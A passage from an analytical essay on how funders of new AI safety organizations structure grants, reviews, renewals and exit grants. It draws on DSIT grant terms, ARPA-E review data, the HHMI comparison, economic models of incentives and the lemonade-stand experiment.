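| Require remedies | The evaluator writes a plan with steps and dates |
| Recover unspent money | The evaluator returns an advance it hasn't used |
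| Terminate | The project ends |

If DSIT requires remedies and the work doesn't improve afterwards, the grantee is in default. The grantee is also in default if DSIT considers its progress unsatisfactory. DSIT may then suspend or reduce payments, end the agreement, or demand back some or all of the money it has already paid. If DSIT thinks the grantee can fix the problem, it must first explain what is wrong and allow reasonable time to fix it.

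The grantee has much less freedom than DSIT. DSIT can change the funded activities by giving reasonable written notice, but the grantee can't change them on its own. A team that discovers a better question in month two has to ask before pursuing it. The agreement's dispute procedure doesn't cover decisions to withhold money or terminate the grant.

Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, even if the other has done nothing wrong. DSIT's general terms set this period at three months, but the grant letter shortens it. Suppose the charity that spends £80,000 a month, £60,000 of it on staff, has promised its employees two months' notice. Even if the founders gave staff notice on the day DSIT wrote to them, the charity would owe nearly three weeks of wages, about £37,000, after the grant ended. Restoring the three-month period would cost DSIT up to £130,000 more for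 a charity of this size, but only if DSIT used the clause.

A no-fault termination clause can matter years after a funder copies it into a contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality*, the US Department of Energy kept one in many clean energy awards mainly because it had always used one in research grants. Some staff objected strenuously. The clause became an "easy kill switch" for an administration that wanted to cancel projects. A funder may have good reasons to want this right, as ARIA did when its forecasts changed, but it should base the notice period on what the grantee owes its staff.

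### When the same person helps and decides

Some reviews help the grantee, and others decide whether it gets more money. When a review is there to help, the founders describe their worst problem and the funder suggests a solution or someone to call, but they may lose their next tranche if they describe the same problem in a review that decides funding.

Suppose the evaluator finds in month four that its tests give different results when it runs them twice. Help from an experienced researcher would raise the chance of fixing them from 50% to 70%. But the founders believe admitting the problem would cut their chance of getting the next tranche from 80% to 60%. The funder would much rather know, but the founders have salaries to pay, and might reasonably keep quiet and hope to fix the tests before anyone asks. By the next review, three months later, the problem would be harder to fix.

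To prevent this, DSIT's agreement requires the grantee to report immediately anything that delays or threatens the work, but a founder who complies also gives DSIT evidence of unsatisfactory progress. The agreement doesn't specify who in the department makes the final decision, so a sensible founder will assume that the grant manager's opinion carries weight.

The funder could have one person advise the team and another decide about money. The adviser would keep the team's problems confidential, except for fraud or danger. But after six months of conversations, the adviser will know far more about the team than anyone could learn from its reports, and the funding decision will be worse if none of that reaches the person making it.

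A cheaper method is to separate the two kinds of review by date. The funder could promise that only the reviews at months six and twelve will affect payments, and that it won't hold problems raised earlier against a team that is working on them. Founders would still have to trust the promise, but they could cite it if the funder broke it.

Independent assessors can also guard against a funder's attachment to its own projects. The US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which pays for large energy projects, used independent assessors at important decision points to reduce bias, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. But between January and June 2025, the office shrank from 285 staff to about 40 and lost all of its assessors. A small safety funder could instead hire outside researchers by the day and choose reviewers who know the subject.

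### What reviews cost the funder

Suppose a funder has 40 grantees and reviews each one four times a year. If each review takes eight hours, including reading, a call, some checking and a written decision, the total is 40 × 4 × 8 = 1,280 hours, or about three-quarters of one person's working year. Monthly reviews of the same length would take 3,840 hours, more than two people's full-time work.

At $100 an hour, four reviews cost $3,200 in wages, which is 0.3% of a $1 million grant but 6% of a $50,000 one. The wages matter less than the other work the grantmaker could have done in that time.

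Coefficient Giving's figures from May 2026 give some idea of how much grantmaking these reviews would displace. It was trying to hire more grantmakers for its AI teams and had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. It expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, to AI projects that year. A new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. At $30 million a year, 1,280 hours of reviews would displace about $23 million of grants.

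This exaggerates the loss, because Coefficient Giving expected the money to stay in an account for another year. Grantmakers also learn from reviews which kinds of teams to back next. But the figure suggests that a funder with plenty of money and few staff should spend its review time mainly on grants where it might change its mind.

### The argument about renewal queues

The hiring appeal started a public argument about whether grantmakers were really so scarce. One critic, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said the fund recruits people temporarily, lets them investigate for a month or two, and moves millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. The critic named five well-known groups that they said could put an extra $10 million to good use. They argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to make quick grants like these too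 if they are worthwhile, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop making them if they aren't.

Coefficient Giving replied that a group can perform well and still have a funding gap. The group may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. Its next project may be worth doing but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for a new grant. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last award, and Coefficient Giving can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal or expansion review that nobody is free to do soon.

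Coefficient Giving also said that it sometimes had private information that made it less keen on a group. It expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects nobody had proposed, which takes much longer than responding to applications. Another participant pointed out that almost all of the five groups had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year.

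The critic's case is strongest for the groups already waiting for a decision. Coefficient Giving knows them and thinks they are doing well, so renewing them at their current size should be quicker than assessing a new applicant. Coefficient Giving's case is stronger for large expansions, because a good record at $1 million a year is weaker evidence of what a team would do with $5 million. Neither side said how many groups were waiting or for how long, and nobody showed that a new organization had closed in the meantime.

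Funders could shorten the queue by extending promising grants for six months at their current budget and saving the full investigation for requests to grow. Someone in the discussion also suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of its reasons applied to each applicant. This would save both funders time, but a group misjudged by one funder would be more likely to lose the other's support too.

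### Working backwards from the last payday

Founders have to apply for renewal long before the money runs out. For example, a new organization might have a 12-month grant that starts on 1 January and have to give its staff two months' notice. The founders need three months to hire researchers, as Apollo did. The funder answers a first inquiry in two weeks, the founders write a full proposal in another two, and the funder decides two months later, as Open Philanthropy aimed to do.

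| Date | What has to happen by then | Research by the full team so far |
|---|---|---:|
| 31 December | The last payday that the grant covers | 9 months |
| 31 October | The funder decides, in case the founders have to give notice | 7 months |
| 31 August | The founders submit a full proposal | 5 months |
| 31 July | The founders send a first inquiry | 4 months |

The first inquiry can therefore describe only four months of research by the full team, which is too early for most first papers. The general rule is:

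**Research the funder can judge = length of grant − hiring time − decision time − notice period**

For a 12-month grant, that is 12 − 3 − 3 − 2 = 4 months. A 24-month grant gives 16 months, so doubling the grant's length quadruples the research available at the first inquiry. For a six-month grant the result is −2, so the founders would have to ask for more money two months before their researchers started work.

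A queue makes this worse. If the funder needs three extra months, the founders must either apply early, with one month of research to show, or apply on time and hear back a month after the last payday. A late answer can do as much harm as a refusal. Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* reports that thousands of projects in the American energy programmes have been waiting for over a year, partly because the Department of Energy hasn't responded to milestones that were supposed to unlock more money.

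The funder could cover the cost of its own delays by agreeing to extend the grant by a month for each month its decision is late after 31 October. For the imagined organization that spends $50,000 a month, a two-month delay would cost $100,000, which the funder could deduct from the new award if it renews. The funder could also ask for a two-page update in October, which would give it two more months of results with almost no extra work for anyone.

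Founders should check whether the grant covers the time they spend applying for more funding. DSIT lets research grantees charge for developing proposals for future research grants, but forbids them to spend the grant on petitioning for additional funding. Grantees could probably charge for writing a proposal for a second study, but probably not for campaigning to enlarge the first grant.

### What ARPA-E did with its reviews

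The most detailed figures on how reviews turn out come from ARPA-E, an agency within the US Department of Energy that funds risky new energy technology. Its average award is $2.3 million. Its program directors, who are scientists and engineers serving short terms, recommend projects for funding and then review them every quarter.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study how program directors managed projects. The directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

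The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of a 2017 assessment of the agency, gives more detail from Goldstein and Kearney's analysis. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database often didn't record a new date or target for an existing milestone. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. The director might also ask whether a milestone the team met had been too easy. On average, project budgets grew by $0.2 million and schedules by half a year.

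Stopping was much rarer. ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, though the chapter elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%. In early 2014 the agency's acting director gave a similar figure, 18 of 362, or about 5%, in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*, although some of the 362 still had time to fail.

Each quarter, directors rated projects green if they were on track, yellow if they had missed milestones but could recover, and red if they had missed a major milestone and might not recover. This is how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

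| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so most projects that got into serious trouble were allowed to continue. A strict rule, such as stopping after two red quarters in a row, would have been easier to apply, but it would have ended some projects that the National Academies found had recovered and run to the end. A third of red ratings improved by the next quarter. That share slightly overstates how often projects recovered, because a project that ARPA-E had just stopped would have had no next rating. A rating might also have improved because the director removed the milestone that the team was missing.

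A safety funder could use ratings like these to save time. The funder with 40 grantees could spend two hours on every review, and another six only when a project was rated yellow or red. If its projects got those ratings as often as ARPA-E's did, reviews would take about 750 hours a year instead of 1,280.

It is harder to tell whether the directors' decisions were good. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size. They conclude that active management can limit the risk of backing uncertain research. Their finding fits with directors cutting the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves could also partly explain the difference, and the study has no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

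ARPA-E also has the same person help and judge a team, which seems to contradict the advice to separate the two roles. This may work there because a team that admits a problem is far more likely to get a new milestone than to lose its funding. Teams also usually have measurable technical targets, so they can hide less. Many belong to universities or companies that can survive the end of one project.

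### Why funders keep paying weak grantees

A grantmaker who stops a grant has to explain the decision to colleagues and tell acquaintances that they will lose their jobs. If the grantmaker chose the team, stopping also means admitting a mistake. Renewing usually needs less explanation, and a struggling team can nearly always offer a plausible reason for its delays and a promising result that is two months away.

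ARPA-E's records allow a rough check of that last explanation. If directors protected projects because they had chosen them, their successors should have been quicker to stop those projects. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, but the National Academies found no significant link between a change and early termination. However, so few projects were terminated that the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

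Funders may also renew a mediocre grantee they have no personal attachment to because they lack the staff to find and check a replacement. If they have unspent money, they may decide, perhaps correctly, that another year of mediocre work is better than nothing.

Continuing after a failed review can also be the correct decision. In the worked example with the blurred milestone, an organization that fails still has a 14% chance of being good. If a good one is worth $6 million, the second tranche of $750,000 buys an expected $860,000 of work, so the funder should pay it. But then the funder would pay regardless of the result, and it could have skipped the review. Before scheduling a review to decide funding, a funder should ask what result would make it stop.

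Funders can also end grants they should renew. In a study of science funding, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that risky grants were renewed markedly less often than safer ones, with a larger penalty for novice investigators and newer areas of research. Most seed grantees in AI safety are new to running an organization and work in a new field. A funder could therefore keep renewing a pleasant team that does dull work but drop an unusual team after its first bad result. Funders can help avoid both errors by writing down the criteria for stopping before the grant starts and asking someone who didn't choose the team to apply them.

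### How exit grants make stopping easier

The decision is difficult partly because the funder often has only two choices, another full year of funding or none. A third option is an exit grant, which might pay for three months in which staff finish their experiments, publish the code and data, look for other jobs and approach other funders.

For the organization that spends $50,000 a month, a three-month exit grant costs $150,000 and a one-year renewal costs $600,000. If offering exit grants made a funder willing to stop funding every weak grantee it wanted to drop, the policy would save money as long as the funder would otherwise have renewed more than one in four of them because it was reluctant to end their funding.

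An exit grant also limits the harm when the funder mistakenly drops a good organization. With the blurred milestone, 56 of every 100 organizations fail the review, and eight of those are good. Giving each of the 56 an exit grant of $150,000 would cost $8.4 million. If V = 6, each good organization that found another funder would be worth $5.25 million after subtracting the cost of its second tranche. The exit grants would therefore cover their cost if they enabled about one in five of the good organizations to survive, assuming that other funders didn't also fund the poor ones.

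The original agreement should include the offer of exit money. A founder who learns about the money only after being refused renewal can't use it to reassure a recruit, and a grantmaker who has to argue for it case by case will sometimes find renewal less work. The amount shouldn't depend on whether the team has reported problems, or founders will have another reason to hide them. DSIT's agreement requires the grantee, on request, to promptly write an exit plan for closing or transferring the work, but it sets aside no extra money for carrying out the plan.

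Other funders may take an exit grant as a sign that the team failed. The first funder can reduce that risk by explaining why it stopped funding the team in a letter the founders can share. A second funder should draw very different conclusions from "We no longer fund this area" than from "the tests didn't work."

### When the funder is the one that stops

A grantee can do everything its funder hoped for and still be unable to renew its grant because the fund has closed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many organizations their first money, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. When the people running it decided to leave in August 2026, they and EA Funds agreed to close it instead of appointing successors. They did so because the fund's identity was so closely tied to the people leaving and its replacement would have a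 somewhat different scope.

Grantees now faced a new team with new priorities, whatever they had achieved. The Transformative AI Fund supports work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where it overlaps with AI, so a biosecurity project unrelated to AI would need another funder. The fund started with $1 million, far less than the nearly $4 million a year its predecessor gave away on average, although EA Funds hopes to raise much more. It also warned applicants to expect slower answers during the first few months.

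The timing could have been especially awkward for some grantees. On the calendar above, a grantee whose last payday was 31 December would have sent its first inquiry at the end of July, just before the fund closed. EA Funds didn't explain in its announcement of the new fund how it would treat renewal requests from existing grantees, but the former head of the old fund advises the new one, which should preserve some knowledge of existing grantees' work.

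Doubts about later funding can also affect which projects get started. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) models venture investors who back less innovative companies when they expect money to be scarce at the next funding round. A safety funder that isn't sure it will exist in two years might similarly choose a project that can finish on its first grant over a more promising one that needs a second grant.

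A funder that plans to close can reduce the disruption to its grantees by telling them before their next renewal date and keeping enough money for exit grants. It can also share its review notes with other funders, with each grantee's permission, and say which grants it would have renewed.

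## Do milestones reward visible but shallow work?

A funder that reviews a new organization after a year can judge only what exists by then. Critics of staged funding argue that founders therefore choose questions that are sure to yield results over more important ones that may not, and publish before the work is ready. In the critics' view, the funder then mistakes a large amount of work that outsiders can easily see and count for progress.

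The concern is that milestones change what founders choose to work on, so that the same founders, with the same money, would have done better research if no later funding had depended on the first year's results. A milestone that wrongly fails a good team is a separate problem, because it can happen even if the team never changed its plans.

Unwritten standards may also encourage visible but shallow work more than written ones do. If a milestone requires one paper and the paper takes three months, the founders lose three months but gain nothing from writing a second. Without a written standard, founders who hope to impress a funder and think they are competing with its other grantees never know when they have produced enough. Abolishing milestones could therefore make shallow work more common if renewal still depended on the funder's impression of the year's work.

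### Why founders might choose visible work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard explanation for this kind of distortion. It models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covers.

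Milestones can also push founders who care about their mission toward visible but shallow work. Suppose they value a month of deep work at 5 points and a month of visible work at 3. Without a milestone, they do only deep work. Now suppose they value renewal at 100 points, and the milestone means that each month of visible work raises their chance of renewal by four percentage points. A month of visible work is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 points, so they switch to it. The funder can switch them back by making renewal depend on neither kind of work, or by finding a way for each month of deep work to raise their chance of renewal by more than two percentage points.

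In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well, as long as the other tasks are important and hard to measure. They also recommend giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A four-person team can't easily divide its work that way, but a funder with many grantees could apply the same idea by holding an evaluations group to dated deliverables and paying a theory group on set dates without requiring any.

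*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models the choice between a familiar method and an untested one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it reveals whether it is better. In a made-up example, a familiar line of research produces a useful result in 60% of years. There is a 45% chance that a new line would produce one every year and a 55% chance that it would never produce any.

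| Plan for two years | Expected results if funding is certain | Expected results if an empty first year ends the grant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay with the familiar line | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Try the new line, and go back if it fails | 1.23 | 0.90 |

The founders should try the new line of research if their funding is guaranteed. But if the funder stops funding anyone who has no results after a year, they should choose more predictable work, even if their only aim is to produce as many useful results as possible.

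In Manso's model, the contract that best encourages exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for later success. Under this contract, someone who starts well and finishes badly can earn less than someone who fails throughout. But Manso found that the threat of dismissal can either increase or reduce exploration, because it discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the familiar method. A funder that worries mainly about idle grantees could reasonably keep the threat.

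Founders can also do the right research but misreport how it is going. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an entrepreneur who makes short-term results look better than they are, so that the venture investor is less likely to abandon the project after an early stage. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), the entrepreneur always does this when the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and equity.

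Their remedy is a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company. Inflated results make conversion more attractive, so an entrepreneur who exaggerates risks losing much of the ownership. A grant can't be converted into ownership, so a nonprofit's founders don't have that reason for restraint. A funder could create a weak substitute by checking the most impressive claims most closely. If founders know that an outsider will rerun any experiment with a striking result before they get a larger award, exaggeration becomes riskier as the claims get bigger.

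### A lemonade stand with a threat of closure

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested some of these ideas in a laboratory with 379 people. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. Each received a letter in which the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell outside the school, but finding it required changing the recipe and price too.

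The main groups played the same game under different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of its profits throughout. A third, on what Ederer and Manso call an exploration contract, received half of its profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures did not reduce its pay. Two more groups had the exploration contract, but anyone who earned less than 800 units in the first ten rounds had to stop. In one of these two groups, people who had to stop received 250 units as they left.

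| Pay scheme | Rounds spent away from the default location, first half | People at the best location by the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploration contract | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract with threat | 47% | 45% |
| Exploration contract with threat and leaving payment | 59% | 65% |

The threat removed nearly all the benefit of a contract that otherwise encouraged exploration well. Players said afterwards that the threat had forced them to concentrate on the business district. This is the closest experimental evidence that milestones reward visible but shallow work, because the threatened players changed their behavior before anyone had judged them.

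The leaving payment seems to have helped, which is a point in favour of promising exit grants in advance, but that result is less secure. The last column leaves out people who had to stop after round ten. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at that stage, chance could explain the difference between the two threatened groups. The leaving payment did increase exploration in the first half, and chance was less likely to explain that increase.

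Ederer and Manso say in a footnote that the harm from the threat depends crucially on players being able to reach the 800-unit threshold without exploring. How far this applies to a research grant therefore depends on whether the team can meet its milestone without exploring. A team can meet a milestone such as "submit a paper" with familiar work, and may miss it by trying something new. A milestone that a team can meet only by testing something uncertain would instead encourage exploration.

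The experiment's design also favours exploration, because players could find the better location within an hour. In safety research, unfamiliar ideas are often wrong, and a team that keeps to a sound method may be doing the most useful thing it can. The players also worked alone for about $24 each, while founders answer to colleagues, care about the subject and can argue with their funder.

The results for players on a fixed wage suggest that funders shouldn't remove every consequence. 55% of these players kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those on the exploration contract. Many of the fixed-wage players said they had tried to finish with as little effort as possible. Founders who left good jobs to work on AI safety probably need less encouragement than these players did, but a funder can't count on that in every case.

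### What the Howard Hughes comparison can show

The best-known evidence from real research comes from American biomedical science. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, typically funds a specific project for three to five years, with deliverables agreed in advance and renewals that are hard to get after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, funds people instead of projects, typically for five years, and lets them change direction. If it decides not to renew their funding, it keeps paying for another two years while they look for other money.

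Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists and dropped people with no good match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

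Appointment by HHMI was associated with 39% more papers overall, 55% more among the most cited 5%, and 97% more among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics also changed more, judging by the keywords on their papers.

HHMI's scientists had more successes and more flops, which suggests that they took bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but fewer flops. But Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the selection panel might have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway.

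The study has two larger limitations for a safety funder. First, the scientists studied were proven, with laboratories and university posts, and most were near or past the tenure decision, whereas the founders of a new organization may never have led a project. Second, HHMI also offered longer awards than the NIH, more money, freedom to change topic, better feedback, a gentler first review and a great deal of prestige. The study can't separate the effect of having no pre-agreed deliverables from the effects of these other differences, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a funder removed only the milestones. The extra output also cost extra money, and HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees.

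The timing of these results is a reason to worry about judging seed grants after a year. The two groups produced about the same amount for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists began to pull ahead only in the fourth or fifth. A reviewer counting papers after one or even two years would have seen no benefit from the freer system.

Azoulay and colleagues begin with Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on it anyway. He took up to four years to get strong evidence, and believed his funding would have ended without it. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work. The case shows what a strict milestone could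 have stopped, but people tell this story because the gamble succeeded, and papers rarely open with scientists who ignored good advice and found nothing.

### What professors say about longer grants

If short deadlines make researchers cautious, longer grants should make them bolder. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea by surveying 4,175 research professors at about 150 American institutions. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

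Riskier projects were chosen by 53% of professors, but on average, offering longer grants had no statistically significant effect on that choice. Doubling the length of the grant raised the share choosing risk by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Longer grants did make professors in general less interested in speed, with a doubling associated with a fall of about four percentage points from an average of 36%.

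Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% shifts professors' choices by only one or two percentage points. Neither size nor length made professors more likely to choose greater accuracy or reliability, which came last with 17%. This is discouraging for funders of safety tests, because much of a test's value lies in its reliability. A longer grant may not make tests more reliable unless someone also checks for reliability.

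Only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey, although their records were similar to those of the professors who didn't. The survey also asked only what they would do with hypothetical grants. More importantly for staged funding, every grant in the survey was guaranteed for its full term, so the survey tests the effect of a longer grant, not the effect of removing a condition that might end it.

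Longer grants didn't make untenured professors bolder, but they may make founders bolder. A founder's main deadline is often the end of the grant, which a longer grant postpones. Untenured professors face a deadline that no grant can move, because their university will judge them on its own timetable. Founders also lack job security, so they may still respond as those professors did. That seems less likely for an organization with one main funder, though the survey didn't test this.

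Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. If the same is true in AI safety, a funder known for strict annual targets would receive fewer proposals for slow research, and might never find out which projects it had missed.

### Evidence from AI safety

There seems to be no study of this kind in AI safety. The direct evidence is a few founders' accounts and funders' statements, and it is mixed.

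Apollo Research and the theory group Dovetail both resisted the pull towards visible output. Apollo kept its interpretability work private past the date it had given donors, and Dovetail released explainers and short posts instead of padding them into papers. However, no payment to Apollo is known to have depended on publishing.

The critics get some support from Timaeus's 2024 appeal, which listed a conference for each proposed project. Researchers trained in universities may just plan their work that way, or the team may have thought donors wanted to see it. A funder can't tell which from the proposal, and the founders may not be sure either.

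Apollo began with tests that companies and governments could use within a year, and later moved towards the harder question of how scheming arises. A critic could say that it had to spend its early years on work that clients could see, while a defender could say that the tests paid for the harder research and taught the team what to ask. Apollo's published updates don't show which interpretation is right.

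Funders have recently paid for long-term research, which is some evidence against the opinion that papers and benchmarks have crowded it out. ARIA pays for theory projects, and Resolution's plans include proofs about training methods that could take years. But Resolution had absorbed Timaeus, a group that already had a list of papers, which suggests that large sums for slow research may still go to people with a visible record. An unknown theorist with the same idea could have been received very differently.

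In the accounts described so far, no founder blames a milestone for a change of topic. This is weak evidence against the claim that milestones reward shallow work, because founders who depend on a few funders have good reason not to complain in public, and a team that never started a risky project has no failed project to write about. Many of the grants also had no known milestones, so they couldn't have shown the effect.

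A large funder could test this fairly with 40 similar seed grants, paying half of them on fixed dates and making the other half's later payments depend on milestones. After a year, outside researchers who didn't know which teams were in which group would rate how ambitious each team's questions were. With 20 teams in each group, the funder would have a reasonable chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between players with and without the threat in the lemonade experiment, but almost no chance of detecting one as small as those in the professors' survey.

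### When papers become easier to produce

AI tools can now write code, run experiments and draft text, so a team can produce a paper with less effort than before. This may make a paper a weaker sign of ability, depending on which teams the tools help most.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one in five new organizations is good, as in the earlier examples. Before the tools arrived, 80% of good teams and 30% of poor ones could produce a decent-looking paper within a year. Now 90% of good teams and 60% of poor ones can.

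| | Chance that a team with a paper is good | Chance that a team without one is good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the tools | 40% | 7% |
| After the tools | 27% | 6% |

A paper has become much weaker evidence that a team is good. Not producing one is still a bad sign, unless the team has told the funder that it is working on something slow. If the tools had helped good teams more, by letting them attempt experiments that weak teams couldn't design, a strong paper might have become more informative. Polish is the feature most likely to have stopped indicating a good team, because a weak team can produce it with little effort.

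The objection to milestones is also weaker when papers take less time to write. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the distortion arises because visible work takes attention away from deeper work. If a required paper takes the founders three weeks instead of the three months it once took, the milestone does less harm, but the funder also learns less from it. If the funder responds by asking for four papers, the founders lose three months again.

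HHMI has long limited how many papers its scientists can submit for renewal. They published 29 on average in their first five years but could submit only five, along with a short research plan. They then had to defend their work in person before a panel of senior scientists from outside HHMI. A safety funder could ask for one piece of work and spend an hour questioning the founders about it. Founders who let an AI system make the important choices would have trouble explaining why they rejected the alternatives. Someone who speaks badly could also explain good research poorly, so the questions should be about decisions, and founders should have time to answer in writing afterwards.

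### What unknown founders would lose

A funder that dropped milestones to avoid rewarding shallow work would still have to decide whom to trust. The freedom HHMI gave researchers depended on very careful selection. Universities nominated candidates for a limited number of places, and the panel wanted to see an important paper written without the candidate's former supervisor. The panel also relied partly on evidence from a stricter funder, since it treated success in winning NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory.

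A new safety organization often has no such record. Without milestones, a funder might rely on the founders' former employers or mutual friends' opinions of them. This can work well when the friends know the research, but it favours people who already live in the right city and attend the right events. Milestones give everyone else a way to earn a second grant. Sean Peters, for example, was new to the field, and his group's hacking study gave a funder a concrete reason to pay for more, though the funder also relied on colleagues' opinions.

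Early publication can improve research too. An outsider may find in an afternoon an error that would have set the team back six months. In Manso's model, timely feedback is essential for exploration, and the NIH gave its grantees no meaningful feedback between funding decisions. But a team benefits from showing people its work whether or not a payment depends on it. It can send a rough draft to five knowledgeable critics without publishing it, which also suits research that could be dangerous to release.

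These replies are good reasons to set some early milestones for unknown teams. They are less convincing for a team that has already passed one or two, because by then the funder has its own evidence of what the founders can do.

### Testing the cures

Reformers mostly want to keep some form of review and change what it rewards.

**Milestones for learning.** A funder can renew a team for running a decisive test, whatever the outcome. In the two-year example above, a team that properly tested the new line would keep its funding after a year without results, so it could again expect 1.23 results. The familiar line would yield at most 1.20, and less if the funder stopped funding teams that had learned nothing, so the new line would again be the better plan. This also addresses the flaw in the lemonade experiment, because a team can't pass by repeating what it already knew.

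The weakness is that a team may learn something trivial. Records of what it tried and why can help a reviewer judge whether it did. Among the fixed-wage lemonade players, those who kept fuller notes reached significantly higher maximum profits, though they weren't reliably more likely to end up at the best location. But nobody graded those notes. Once a grant depends on notes, founders will write them to impress the reviewer and use AI tools to make them look thorough.

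Experts who read unfinished work can credit a good idea that hasn't yet become a paper, which is what the founders in the points example needed. But the NIH's reviewers were also experts, and they unanimously opposed the project that made Capecchi famous. HHMI scientists' applications to the NIH also received worse scores than those of the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that such panels crowd out exploration, though they acknowledge that the scientists may have put less effort into applying because they had other funding.

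Experts seem better at judging whether work was done well than at predicting whether an unusual idea will succeed, so the funder should ask them only about the quality of the work. It could also fund a proposal when just one of three reviewers is enthusiastic, since using an average score tends to exclude work that divides opinion. Either choice will let through some bad projects that a cautious panel would have rejected.

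Longer first grants can strengthen the case for trying a new line of work. In a three-year version of the earlier example, a single review ends funding for any team that has no results yet. If the review comes after year one, trying the new line yields 1.35 results on average and the familiar one 1.32. If it comes after year two, the gap widens to 1.88 against 1.70, because a team whose first attempt failed has had time for a second.

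The professors' survey suggests that longer grants would have a modest effect on risk-taking, and that researchers would welcome extra time but wouldn't give up much money for it. On average, professors would trade only about $57,000 of a grant worth roughly $780,000 for another year. A small organization could give up even less, because it would have to keep paying its staff during the extra time. A longer grant therefore has to be larger, so the funder stands to lose more if the team is weak. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of venture capital, paying more at the start protects a company from a later shortage of money but reduces the value of being able to stop funding it. Longer first grants are therefore easiest to justify for theory and other slow work, where a review at month 12 would have little evidence to assess.

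**A funder can promise not to penalize an honest negative result**, but the promise is hard to keep. When an idea fails, the funder learns that it was probably bad and may do best to stop paying. Founders can foresee this. In Manso's model, the promise changes behaviour only if the funder commits to it in advance, including to keep funding the work when it would later prefer to stop.

Promising to renew every team with an honest negative result would be too expensive. In the worked example, 68 of every 100 organizations fail the sharp milestone. If half of them had honest negative results, renewing those 34 at $750,000 each would cost $25.5 million, and only about two of them would be good. The promise might also make the funder choosier about initial grants, and it would probably reject the strangest proposals first.

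The funder could promise only to judge the team on how well it tested the idea and on what it proposes to try next. A result would count as honest if the team had said in advance what evidence would weigh against the idea, and had shared enough for an outsider to follow the reasoning. Teams that the funder still declined would each get a $150,000 exit grant, which would cost $5.1 million if all 34 teams received one.

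Founders will believe such a promise once they have seen a funder keep it. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's recent achievements predicted the second decision but not the first. HHMI's scientists had noticed that the first review was lenient. A new safety funder has no track record, but it could publish each year how many grantees reported that their main idea had failed and how many of those it went on to fund.
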